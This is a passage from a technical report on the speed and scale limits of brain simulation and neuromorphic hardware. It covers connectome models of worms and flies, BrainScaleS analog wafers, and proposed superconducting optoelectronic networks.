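A hop on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds. A simulated connection with a biological delay of 1 millisecond could therefore run at most about 930 times faster than real time, and one with a delay of 10 milliseconds about 9,300 times faster. A million-fold speed-up would need delays of more than a second, far longer than a spike takes to cross a brain. Even if signals travelled at the speed of light, a connection with a 10-millisecond delay could not run more than 60,000 times faster than biology if it had to cross a 50-metre hall.

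Some programs avoid waiting by letting each processor continue for several steps without checking that every spike has arrived, as Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do in *OACM*. If a spike arrives late, the affected neuron goes back to a saved state and repeats the steps it missed. If the neuron had fired a spike that it shouldn't have, it sends an "anti-spike" to cancel it. On a model of a marmoset's brain with up to 174 nodes, this method was at most 1.4 times faster than the simulator they had started from.

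More processors would still speed up the simulation, up to a point. In the human-sized run, each core handled about 7,700 neurons. Giving every neuron its own core would take 86 billion cores and make the run at most 7,700 times faster, even if communication between cores took no time.

### Size without a brain's wiring

The LineShine network has as many neurons as a human brain, but its wiring is mostly statistical. Feng and colleagues started from magnetic resonance images, which divide the brain into small blocks called voxels. They gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They took the probability that one voxel connects to another from a second kind of scan, which follows the movement of water along bundles of axons. The program then drew the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve.

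This model divides the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons into 18,432 voxels, or about 870,000 neurons per voxel. The scans don't show which of those neurons connect to each other. Two people with similar scans would get nearly the same model, even if one spoke only Japanese and the other only Portuguese.

The evidence that the model behaves like a brain is also limited. Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels. Firing is steady in the normal version and more clustered and irregular in a version meant to represent epilepsy. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match scans of brain activity, and that no recording method captures spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity together. They left out plasticity because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain.

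Like the INC-3000, their program can regenerate synapses instead of storing them, which suits a simulation but not an emulation. In a test on a small part of the brain, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex made a similar distinction, saying that researchers may manage simulations as large as a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain" (quoted by Tangermann).

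### Worms

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the obvious animal to start with, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) put a model of all 302 neurons on a single Loihi 2, an experimental neuromorphic chip from Intel. They took the model from OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the worm, and translated it into a form the chip can run.

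The chip ran the model 514 to 1,211 times faster than NEURON, a widely used simulation program. These figures compare one simulation with another, so they don't mean that the model runs a thousand times faster than a worm's nervous system. Rosen and colleagues also tested accuracy against NEURON, by comparing spikes and voltages. This test shows whether the chip reproduces the original model accurately, but not whether that model behaves like a real worm.

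A wiring map alone is probably not enough to emulate a brain. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated neurons in the worm C. elegans one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring map predicted, partly because neurons also release signalling molecules that reach cells they share no synapse with. The worm's map has been available for four decades, but nobody has built a simulated worm that reproduces the full behaviour of a living one.

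### The fruit fly

The FlyWire consortium published the best-known map of an adult fly's brain in 2024. The map covers about 140,000 neurons. Researchers had cut the brain into some 7,000 slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and people then corrected its mistakes, which took an estimated 33 person-years.

In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model that runs. They used the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit for every neuron and set the strength of each connection with a simple rule:

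strength = number of synapses × sign × constant.

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software had predicted whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory from the appearance of its synapses. The constant is the same for the whole brain, and Shiu and colleagues chose it so that the model gave reasonable firing rates.

Despite these simplifications, the model made useful predictions. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends a fly's mouthparts. They then switched the predicted neurons on or off in living flies, and most of the predictions held. A similar test worked for the circuit that controls antenna cleaning. So for some reflexes, wiring alone explains much of the behavior. The model is weaker evidence about the rest of a fly's behavior, because it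 has no activity until someone stimulates it, and it can't learn.

Felix Wang and colleagues later ran the fly's wiring map on 12 Loihi 2 chips. Rosen and colleagues call this strong evidence that such hardware is becoming able to run real wiring maps. Wang's team found the chips orders of magnitude faster than conventional simulators, and the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. A large part of the work was fitting the map into the chips' small memories, because a fly's wiring is very irregular, with a few neurons that have far more connections than the rest.

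In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks, cleans itself and feeds, and promoted it as the upload of a fly's brain. The company had connected Shiu's model to an existing physics simulation of a fly's body. Critics thought "upload" was much too strong. The FlyWire map ends at the neck, but the circuits that coordinate a fly's legs are in the nerve cord, further down the body. Other software therefore has to turn a few signals from the brain model into steps, and much of what looks lifelike in the video comes from that software. The demonstration shows that a brain model can control which behaviour a simulated body performs. To show that it was an emulation, the company would have to compare the simulated fly's behaviour with that of real flies in many situations, ideally including the fly that supplied the map, but that fly died before the mapping began.

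### What is missing for a mammal

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a review whose authors include Shiu and Arkhipov, divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building a model from both. Each stage is much harder for a mammal's brain than for a fly's.

A map from an electron microscope shows which synapses exist and how large they are. A synapse's size is a reasonable but indirect guide to its strength. The map doesn't show how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, which depends on its ion channels. It also doesn't show the concentration of neuromodulators, which changes from minute to minute, or the rules by which synapses change. Researchers have to measure these things in living tissue, usually in other animals, and assume that the results apply to the mapped brain.

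Learning can fill some of these gaps. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of part of the fly's visual system with the connections fixed by a wiring map. They trained the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses until the network could detect motion. Its activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, which they hadn't used in training. Knowing what this circuit is for helped them, but nobody can write down a comparable task for most of the human cortex.

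Scale is the other obstacle. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain is roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes.

Correcting the map would be a bigger problem than storing it. At the fly project's rate of 33 person-years for 140,000 neurons, a human cortex with 20 billion neurons would take almost five million person-years. Human neurons are also much larger than a fly's and have more branches to check. The cost therefore depends almost entirely on how far software can replace people. A budget of a billion dollars would allow about 14 dollars per neuron for a mouse's brain, which has 70 million neurons, and just over one cent per neuron for a human brain.

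### Whether a fast cortex needs a map

Emulating a particular person's mind requires a map of that person's brain, because its synapses store their memories and habits. It is less clear whether a machine needs such a map just to think as well as a person. The answer affects how soon a fast artificial cortex could exist.

Some researchers think that the cortex's learning rules would be enough. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the cortex looks much the same whether it processes sight, sound or touch, and suggested that it does the same basic operation throughout. Jeff Hawkins based the argument of *On Intelligence* on this idea. Mriganka Sur and colleagues found support for it when they redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons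 in the visual cortex do. If one kind of tissue can learn either job, engineers could build the tissue, give it experience and let it wire itself.

The size of the genome seems to support the same conclusion. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, which can hold at most 750 megabytes of information. Even one bit for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, so the genome must contain rules for growing and adjusting connections rather than a list of them.

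The opposing view is that those rules include a great deal of structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Anthony Zador argued this in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), noting that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that most animals have little time to learn skills before they need them. On this view, 750 megabytes is a lot of room for wiring rules, and a uniform sheet of learning tissue would lack most of them. The ferret results are partly consistent with this, because the rewired area was less orderly than a normal visual cortex. The cortex also develops while constantly exchanging signals with older parts of the brain, which direct its attention and supply its motives.

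The learning view is more convincing on whether a map is strictly necessary. A child's brain becomes capable without a copy of anyone's synapses, so rules and experience must be enough, if "rules" includes the initial wiring. Zador's argument is about how hard it would be to find those rules. Maps of a few small regions, or of a mouse brain, might reveal much of the initial wiring and would cost far less than scanning a person's brain.

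A cortex that has to learn depends more on speed than one that starts with a finished map. Twenty years of experience would take 640 years at the speed of the mouse simulation, and those models don't yet learn. At 20 times real time it would take a year, and at a million times about ten and a half minutes, if somebody could supply the experience that quickly. Engineers who didn't know the right rules would have to try many versions and train each one long enough to see whether it worked. With a real-time factor of 15, one trial with a year of experience would take 15 years.

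## BrainScaleS: analog circuits a thousand to ten thousand times faster than neurons

BrainScaleS-1, a machine that researchers at Heidelberg University built from analog circuits, runs 10,000 times faster than living tissue. At that speed, a year of brain activity takes about 53 minutes. This is 500 times faster than neuroAIx, but 100 times slower than the million-fold speedup this report considers. Its networks are also small, and no two of its neurons behave exactly alike. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, normally runs 1,000 times faster than living tissue.

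### A circuit in place of a calculation

Digital machines calculate each neuron's voltage from an equation. In BrainScaleS, each neuron is a circuit with a real voltage that obeys the equation. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, stress that nothing solves a differential equation while the network runs. (The Heidelberg group calls this emulation, but it doesn't mean copying a particular brain.)

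The main parts of the circuit are a capacitor, which stores charge, and a conductance, through which the charge leaks away. The voltage V follows

C dV/dt = −g (V − E) + I,

where C is the capacitance, g is the conductance, E is the resting voltage and I is the current from the synapses. Dividing by g gives the leaky integrate-and-fire equation of the square-millimetre model, with the time constant

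τ = C ÷ g.

A circuit therefore runs faster if its capacitor is smaller or its conductance is larger. To take round numbers, a nerve cell with a capacitance of 250 picofarads and a conductance of 12.5 nanosiemens has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A circuit with 2 picofarads and 1 microsiemens has a time constant of 2 microseconds, which is 10,000 times shorter. The smaller capacitor contributes a factor of 125 and the larger conductance a factor of 80.

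A larger conductance means a larger current at the same voltage, and BrainScaleS uses larger currents than many other analog chips. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (Indiveri and Liu, 2015) describes circuits that use only the tiny currents that flow before a transistor fully switches on. These circuits need few transistors but tend to be slow. BrainScaleS-1 instead uses transistors that are fully on.

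The circuits also include two currents that the square-millimetre model lacks. One makes the voltage shoot up as it nears the threshold, and the other builds up with each spike and makes the neuron less likely to fire again. Only the neurons and synapses are analog, and spikes travel between them as digital messages.

Analog circuits have no time steps, so the 0.1-millisecond cycle that limits digital machines doesn't apply, and a large network runs as fast as a small one. The drawback is that every neuron needs its own circuit. A digital processor can simulate hundreds of neurons in turn, but an analog circuit can't switch between neurons because its voltage never stops changing, which also means the network can't be paused.

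### A whole wafer of neurons

Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into separate chips. The Heidelberg group left a 20-centimetre wafer whole and added a layer of wiring with about 160,000 connections across the borders between chips. Each wafer has 384 usable chip positions with 512 neuron circuits each, for a total of 196,608 neurons, and 43 million synapses.

Every wafer has some faulty parts. Schmidt, Montes and colleagues (2023), in *From Clean Room to Machine Room*, tested a wafer with 356 chips that could host neurons. This left about 182,000 neuron circuits and 40 million synapses, and roughly a tenth of those neurons failed calibration. The team's largest network at that time was a chain of 190 groups of 100 neurons, in which each group excites the next. A burst of spikes took 60 microseconds to travel down the chain, compared with 600 milliseconds at biological speed.

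One square millimetre of cortex has about 0.3 billion synapses, seven times as many as a perfect wafer. Each neuron circuit on the wafer accepts only 220 synapses, but neurons in the square-millimetre model receive almost 3,900 on average. One neuron with that many inputs needs 18 joined circuits, so even a perfect wafer would hold only about 11,000 such neurons.

Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, therefore ran a reduced version with 7,712 neurons and 2.37 million synapses. It has a tenth of the model's neurons but under 1% of its synapses, because each neuron has fewer partners and the wafer's wiring could not fit every connection. They strengthened the remaining synapses to make up for the missing input, and lengthened the synapses' time constants because the hardware could not make them short enough. The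 firing rates were similar to those in a NEST simulation of the same reduced network, which is a weaker test than full-size simulations have to pass.

The wafer handled 162 billion synaptic events per second, compared with 19 billion for neuroAIx. If it drew its maximum power of two kilowatts, it used about 12 nanojoules per event, a quarter of neuroAIx's figure. Its real power use was probably lower. Twelve nanojoules is between 16,000 and 630,000 times the energy the brain uses per synaptic event, based on the range Senk and colleagues give.

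These figures exclude setup time. Loading a new network took about a minute. After that, changing the synapses and simulating ten seconds of brain activity took about ten seconds, although the network was active for only one millisecond of that time. Short experiments therefore ran no faster than a living brain, and only long runs got the full speed-up.

### Calibrating uneven circuits

No two manufactured transistors are exactly alike, so two neuron circuits with the same settings behave differently. Calibration finds the settings that make each circuit behave as the experimenter wants.

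The 2023 study by Schmidt and colleagues shows how a control current sets the length of the refractory period, the pause after each spike.

1. The software sets every neuron's resting voltage above its threshold, so that it fires continuously.
2. It sets the control current to its maximum, which makes the pause as short as possible, and measures the interval between spikes.
3. It repeats the measurement at lower currents. The increase in the interval is the length of the pause.
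4. It fits a curve, current = 1 ÷ (c₀ + c₁ × pause), and saves the two constants for that neuron.

When a user later asks for a pause of two milliseconds, the software looks up the constants and calculates the current. Other properties, such as the threshold and the time constants, need similar procedures, often in a fixed order because some depend on others.

Some variation always remains after calibration. In *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017) found that thresholds still varied by about 0.5% and time constants by 10%. Much of this variation came from BrainScaleS-1's analog memory, which stored a slightly different value each time the software wrote to it. The synapses were even harder to calibrate. The equipment could record only 12 neurons at a time, so the group measured a sample and used one average correction for the whole wafer.

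Training on the hardware can make up for much of this. Schmitt and colleagues trained a small network to recognise five handwritten digits, first in ordinary software and then on the wafer. In each round on the wafer, they recorded its spikes, calculated corrections from an approximate software model, and wrote the new synapse strengths back. After a few dozen rounds, the network was almost as accurate as the software version. Copying a network from a brain would be harder, because its synapses would all come out slightly wrong, and BrainScaleS-1 has only 16 levels of synapse strength.

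BrainScaleS-2 has 64 levels and stores its settings digitally. It has a converter for every neuron, so it can measure all of them at once and calibrate itself on the chip. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2019) describes how the designers practised calibration before manufacture, using simulated chips with random flaws.

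### Why BrainScaleS-2 runs at 1,000

A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. Its designers chose capacitances and conductances that make its time constants a thousand times shorter than a living neuron's. The analog circuits could run faster, as BrainScaleS-1 shows, but a lower speed makes the digital parts around them much easier to build.

One of those parts handles learning. On BrainScaleS-1 the learning rule was largely fixed in the circuits. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) calls this the system's main shortcoming. BrainScaleS-2 has two small processors that read the activity at each synapse and change its strength according to any rule a user programs. The neurons run without pausing, so the processors have to keep up. At 10,000 times biological speed, they would have a tenth as long to do the same work as at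 1,000 times.

Spike traffic is the other problem. If neurons run a thousand times faster, they also send a thousand times as many spikes per second, and *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors*, a review of such machines, traces most of BrainScaleS-1's design decisions to this fact. The number of neurons that one digital link can serve is

link capacity ÷ (firing rate × speed-up).

Each input line to BrainScaleS-2's analog core accepts one spike every 8 nanoseconds, or 125 million per second. The table shows how many neurons one line could serve if each fired three times per biological second. It also shows what happens to a delay of 1.3 microseconds, the longest a spike normally takes to travel between chips in the newest BrainScaleS-2 machine.

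| Speed-up | A 10-millisecond time constant becomes | Neurons per input line | A 1.3-microsecond delay equals, in biological time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 42,000 | 1.3 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 1 microsecond | 4,200 | 13 milliseconds |
| 1,000,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 42 | 1.3 seconds |

At a speed-up of 1,000, the delay is similar to the time a spike takes to reach a nearby neuron in a brain. At 10,000 it is longer than the neuron's time constant, and at a million the network would no longer behave like brain tissue. BrainScaleS-1 avoided some of this delay by keeping most traffic on the wafer. But when its neurons fired quickly, the group could record only 30 of them, because the wafer's external connections could not carry more.

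Small networks can perform simple tasks at these speeds. In *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate*, Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on BrainScaleS-2 to tell four simple patterns apart. The network classified each pattern in less than 10 microseconds and could process at least 20,000 per second. This is direct evidence that a thousandfold speedup over biology can apply to a network's answers and not only to its parts, though the task was very easy.

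### Connecting more chips

Since 2025, most of the effort has gone into making BrainScaleS-2 larger rather than faster. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes a system that connects chips through FPGAs, as neuroAIx does. In tests with four chips, a spike took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips. Users can lower the speed-up if this delay is too long for a particular network.

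A full rack unit will have 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses. The next step is at least 120 chips, with 61,000 neurons and 15 million synapses. That would be only about a third of the size of a BrainScaleS-1 wafer, with about a twentieth of the synapses in a square millimetre of cortex. The expansion would add about 0.4 microseconds to the delay. The FPGAs use more than ten times as much power as the analog chips they connect.

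Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) propose replacing the FPGA connections with a grid of small routing chips in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*. Settings and measurements would travel with error checks, and the router would resend anything that arrived damaged. Spikes would travel without this protection, because a resent spike would arrive at the wrong time and a network should tolerate losing a few. In simulation, a spike took 16 nanoseconds to cross from one router to the next, though a finished router would be somewhat slower. At a million-fold speed-up, a 16-nanosecond hop would take 16 milliseconds of biological time.

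Nobody has built this grid yet. Heinemann and Schemmel note that the analog circuits don't benefit from newer manufacturing processes the way digital processors do. When the group moved from 180-nanometre to 65-nanometre technology, it used most of the space it gained for extra features rather than more neurons. At 43 million synapses per wafer, a network with the 100 trillion synapses of a human brain would need about 2.3 million wafers.

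### A fast brain needs a fast world

Brains learn partly by acting and seeing what happens. An analog network can't be paused while a slow body responds, so the body and its surroundings have to be sped up too. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) describes three setups that do this. In two of them, the chip's own processors simulate both the body and its surroundings.

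One was a simplified version of the video game Pong. The network received the horizontal position of the ball and chose where to move the paddle, and the processor rewarded it for aiming well. After each attempt, the processor changed every synapse according to

change in strength ∝ (R − R̄) × e.

R is the reward, R̄ is its recent average, and e measures how closely the spikes on the two sides of the synapse followed each other. A synapse therefore became stronger if it had been active before a better-than-usual result. The network learned to keep the ball near the middle of the paddle. It could do this with uncalibrated neurons because learning weakened the synapses that would have made overexcitable neurons fire at the wrong time.

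The other simulation was an insect that had to find its way home. The network imitated the part of a bee's brain that tracks direction and distance, which lets the bee return to its nest after a winding flight. It used 18 neurons, compared with 90 in the model it was based on. Each flight lasted 200 milliseconds, or 200 seconds in biological time. For the first 50 milliseconds, the insect wandered at random while the network received signals about its heading and speed. Then two motor neurons took over the steering. The network and the simulated body exchanged signals every 100 microseconds. The insect reliably returned to its starting point and circled there.

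The remaining setup used a real robotic arm that moves a light sensor across a screen. Schreiber and colleagues had to make the arm as light and simple as possible so that it could respond quickly enough. They proposed tasks such as following a moving dot, but didn't report how well the network performed them.

*Closing the loop* (Stradmann and Schemmel, 2024) reports an experiment in which the chip controlled a physical machine, a small electric motor. A sensor measured the motor's angle and sent it to the chip as spikes. Six neurons, trained to copy an ordinary motor controller, then switched the current in the motor's coils on and off in the right sequence and kept the motor turning. At the motor's rated speed of 205 turns per minute, one turn takes 0.29 seconds, which is almost five minutes of biological time for the network. The link to the outside could carry at most 1.5 million spikes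 per second, or only 1,500 per biological second, while a human optic nerve has about a million fibres.

Physical bodies soon cannot keep up as the speed-up grows, because making the same movement k times faster takes k² times the force. A thousand-fold speed-up takes a million times the force, which is why the robot had to be so light. At a million-fold speed-up, an arm that normally moves half a metre in half a second would have to travel at 1,000 kilometres per second.

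A simulated world has no such limit, but something has to compute it. The insect's world was simple enough for a small processor to update every 100 microseconds. At a million-fold speed-up, the processor would have 100 nanoseconds for each update, or a hundred cycles of a one-gigahertz clock. That might be enough for Pong, but not for a realistic world with objects, weather and other people. An artificial cortex could learn a million times faster than a person only if its surroundings sped up just as much. It could learn fastest from material that involves little or no waiting, such as stored text, simple games and mathematics.

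## A proposed brain of superconductors and light

A superconducting optoelectronic network computes with superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and sends its spikes as flashes of light. Jeffrey Shainline, Sonia Buckley and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed it in *Superconducting optoelectronic circuits for neuromorphic computing* (2016). Published estimates of its speed range from 30,000 to a million times that of a brain, and no other detailed hardware design comes as close to a million-fold speedup. So far, engineers have built only its parts and some very small networks.

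### One spike, step by step

A spike passes from one neuron to the next as follows:

1. The first neuron's light source, a light-emitting diode (LED), gives off about 10,000 infrared photons. They enter a waveguide, a thin strip that guides light across the chip.
2. The waveguide branches, and a few photons reach each of roughly a thousand synapses.
3. Each synapse has a superconducting nanowire with a current of about 10 microamps. A single photon has enough energy to destroy the superconductivity. The wire briefly becomes resistive, and its current moves into a neighbouring circuit.
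4. That circuit adds a little current to a superconducting loop. The amount depends on the strength of the synapse, which a separate control current sets.
5. Current in a loop without resistance circulates indefinitely, so a loop can serve as memory. Where the signal should fade, as it does in a living neuron, a small resistor drains the loop at a chosen rate.
6. The second neuron adds up the signals from its synapses. They flow through a Josephson junction, two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. Up to a certain critical current, the junction has no resistance. Above it, the junction produces a voltage pulse, so the critical current acts as the neuron's threshold.
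7. The pulse is only about a millivolt, but the transistors that control the LED need nearly a volt. A superconducting amplifier makes up the difference, and the second neuron sends out its own flash.

The flash is the same size every time, and the strength of each connection is set electronically at the receiving end, so the network needs very little light. Primavera and Shainline (2021), in *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware*, calculate how little. If an average of N photons arrive and the wire detects a share p of them, the chance of missing a spike is

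P(miss) = e^(−pN).

With p at 70%, seven photons are enough to register more than 99% of spikes. Living synapses are much less reliable, transmitting between 5% and 80% of spikes.

The detectors limit speed more than the junctions, which react in about 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The detectors that factories can make most reliably respond up to 20 million times a second. *Optoelectronic Intelligence* (Shainline, 2020) estimates from this rate that a brain-scale system could run 30,000 times faster than a brain. *Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI* (Shainline, 2026) assumes faster detectors and 100 million spikes a second, "roughly a million times faster than biological neurons".

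The million-fold figure compares the machine's top rate with a neuron that fires 100 times a second. It is fairer to use a neuron's maximum rate of 1,000 times a second, which makes the machine 100,000 times faster. At that speed, a subjective year would take a little over five minutes.

### Light in place of shared wires

A logic circuit on an ordinary chip can drive only about ten others directly. Each extra wire adds resistance and capacitance, which slow the signal and increase the current it needs. A neuron has thousands of targets, so most neuromorphic chips send spikes as addressed messages over shared links. When many neurons fire at once, the messages queue.

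Photons are electrically neutral, so a waveguide has no capacitance to charge, and one flash can split among as many targets as it has photons. Each connection has its own path, so a spike never waits for other traffic. But the wiring is set during manufacturing, so learning can change the strength of a connection but can't create one where no waveguide exists.

Shainline (2018), in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, uses a result from network theory to show why neurons need so many connections. In a random network of N neurons, the average number of connections k that each one needs is

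k = exp[(ln N − 0.577) ÷ L + ½],

where L is the average number of steps between two neurons. To keep L at two, a network of 100,000 neurons needs about 400 connections per neuron, and a network of a million needs about 1,200. If neurons had only ten connections each, a signal would take many more steps to cross the network, and each step would add a delay.

### Why the machine has to stay near 4 kelvin

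The whole network operates at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C), the temperature of liquid helium, because the detectors and junctions stop superconducting if they get much warmer. The cold also lets engineers make the LEDs from silicon, which gives off very little light at room temperature. Otherwise, they would have to attach millions of light sources made from other semiconductors to silicon wafers, which nobody can yet do cheaply.

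Removing one watt of heat at this temperature takes roughly a kilowatt of electricity. But a comparable detector at room temperature needs about 5,000 photons to register a spike, even with a perfect light source, which is about 700 times the seven photons the cold detector needs. This saving nearly cancels the extra energy used for cooling, and Primavera and Shainline conclude that the two approaches would use similar energy per spike. Shainline expected in 2018 that cooling would also make the light sources about a hundred times more efficient, which would make the cold design much more efficient overall.

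Dim flashes should also allow the cold design to use small LEDs. It is hard to get more than a microwatt from the smallest LEDs, so a room-temperature network that fired more than a million times a second might need lasers.

Refrigeration is established technology, and superconducting quantum computers need temperatures about a hundred times lower than this design does. Shainline estimates that a refrigerator for a system with 10 trillion synapses would cost about $6 million, a fifth of the system's equipment cost.

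### Ten billion neurons in a two-metre cube

Shainline, Bryce Primavera and Jeff Chiles make the boldest published claim in a chapter of *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computing with light. They expect 10 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human cortex by their count, to fit in a cube two metres on a side. The machine would use a megawatt or less and run more than a hundred thousand times faster than a brain.

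The size is plausible if the proposed wafers work. Each 30-centimetre wafer would hold a million neurons and a billion synapses, so a machine with 10 billion neurons would need 10,000 wafers. With 36 wafers in each layer, the cube would have about 280 layers, seven millimetres apart. It would have 10 trillion synapses, a tenth of the minimum that Ross gives for a human brain.

The three researchers don't say whether the megawatt includes cooling. It probably does, since they call it the consumption of the "entire system" and compare it with that of whole supercomputers. Elsewhere in the chapter, they multiply the network's energy use by 500 to allow for refrigeration, so if the megawatt excluded cooling, the refrigerators would need another 500 megawatts.

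Whether a megawatt is enough depends mainly on the light sources. Suppose each neuron fires three times per biological second, as in the model of a square millimetre of cortex. At 100,000 times brain speed, the synapses would receive 3 × 10¹⁸ spikes per second. Seven photons carry 0.9 attojoules, so the light that reaches the synapses amounts to just 2.7 watts. If a share η of the electrical energy arrives as light, then

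total power ≈ 500 × 2.7 watts ÷ η.

| Efficiency of the optical link (η) | Heat produced at 4 kelvin | Power including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005%, in NIST's first silicon link | 5.4 megawatts | 2.7 gigawatts |
| 0.1%, the goal Shainline set in 2020 | 2.7 kilowatts | 1.4 megawatts |
| 1% | 270 watts | 0.14 megawatts |

To run on a megawatt including cooling, the machine would therefore need links about 2,700 times more efficient than the first one. This estimate leaves out the Josephson circuits. At Shainline's 2018 figure of one watt per million neurons, the whole machine would produce 10 kilowatts of heat and need at least five megawatts of power including cooling.

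Even five megawatts would be very little power. At the 0.1% goal, each synaptic event would use about 450 femtojoules, including cooling. That is within the brain's range of 19 to 760 femtojoules and about 100,000 times less than neuroAIx uses per event.

### How large a fast network can be

Shainline's 2018 paper also asks how large a network can grow before its parts are too far apart to work together. The argument starts from the theory that brain regions combine information by firing in a shared rhythm. For one neuron to influence another within a single cycle, its signal has to arrive before the cycle ends. If signals travel at speed v and the rhythm has frequency f, the greatest distance between them is

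d = v ÷ f.

If each neuron takes up a width w, the number that can take part is

N = (v ÷ wf)ⁿ,

where n is 2 for a flat sheet and 3 for a solid block. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the largest possible sheet to a quarter of its neurons, and the largest block to an eighth.

Shainline checks the formula against the human cortex, with n = 2. Signals there travel at about 2 metres per second. The theta rhythm, which many neuroscientists think links distant regions, has about six cycles per second. With a width of 2.4 micrometres per neuron, the formula gives 19 billion neurons, close to the actual 16 billion.

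The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shainline calculated the width by dividing the area of the cortex by its number of neurons, which puts the number of neurons on both sides of the comparison. The check shows only that a signal can travel 33 centimetres in one theta cycle and that a flattened cortex is about 31 centimetres across. This is consistent with slow axons limiting the size of brains, but doesn't prove it. The predicted number of neurons also differs by a factor of four between the ends of the theta range, four and eight cycles per second.

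Using light makes the limit much looser. At a million cycles per second, light travels 300 metres per cycle, enough to cross a large data centre. Shainline calculates that at the brain's frequencies, an optical network could have ten billion times as many synapses as a brain, even though each synapse would be nearly a thousand times wider than a biological one.

A designer could use some of that advantage for speed. At 100,000 times brain speed, the theta rhythm would have 600,000 cycles per second, and light would travel 500 metres in each cycle. A flat network 500 metres wide could hold about four times as many synapses as a human cortex. At a million times brain speed, light would travel only 50 metres per cycle, and a flat network of that width could hold only about 4% as many synapses as a cortex, so the wafers would have to be stacked. The two-metre cube is far smaller than either distance.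 Both distances are somewhat overstated, because light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in a vacuum, and a round trip halves the range.

### What exists so far

The NIST group demonstrated most of the parts separately. Its first link between a silicon LED and a superconducting detector on the same chip worked, but with the very low efficiency shown in the table. In 2019, the group used a superconducting amplifier on one chip to switch an LED on another. It also made layered waveguides that connected each of ten inputs to each of ten outputs.

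In 2022, the group built synapses that respond to single photons, with adjustable strengths and signals that fade at a chosen rate. Lab Manager reported that the next milestone was to combine them with light sources on the same chip to make complete neurons. The group later added to the synapse a memory cell made from superconducting loops. Shainline says such cells can store up to about 12 bits and take a nanosecond to program.

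Nobody has yet shown the complete manufacturing process. The 2025 chapter divides it into five stages, all on one wafer: transistors and light sources, amplifiers, waveguides, detectors, and Josephson circuits. The chapter's first goal is a "cortex on a chip" with 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. Faults will also be a problem at scale, because even the best detector yield that Primavera and Shainline cite, 99.7%, would leave three million dead synapses on a wafer with a billion.

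Shainline left NIST in October 2024 to start the company Great Sky, according to his Silicon Flatirons biography, *Jeff Shainline*. In March 2026, Great Sky announced $14 million in funding and a long-term goal of building machines that have more neurons than a human brain and run a million times faster.

The company has designed three wafers and sent them for manufacture. Shainline reports that the first sorted up to 10 million small images per second, and the second classified more than a million spoken words per minute. The third is reprogrammable and has 1,008 adjustable parameters. If one parameter corresponds to one synapse, the cube would need ten billion times as many. Shainline expects to reach 100 million parameters in about three years.

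An outside laboratory has since helped test the technology. In October 2026, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* described three tests on Great Sky's largest chip so far. In two, the chip looked for anomalies and signs of disruption in recorded data from a fusion reactor, keeping up with a million samples per second. The third used simulated data to predict a type of plasma instability. The results are good evidence that small superconducting networks can do useful work at high speed, but none of the tests examined whether light can connect millions of neurons.

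On 1 December 2026, Great Sky announced a partnership with imec, a Belgian semiconductor research centre that has also invested in the company. According to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*, the partners plan proof-of-concept chips that combine superconducting circuits with standard transistors, which nobody has done at this scale. The full design needs both because transistors control the LEDs.

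### Faster neurons without light

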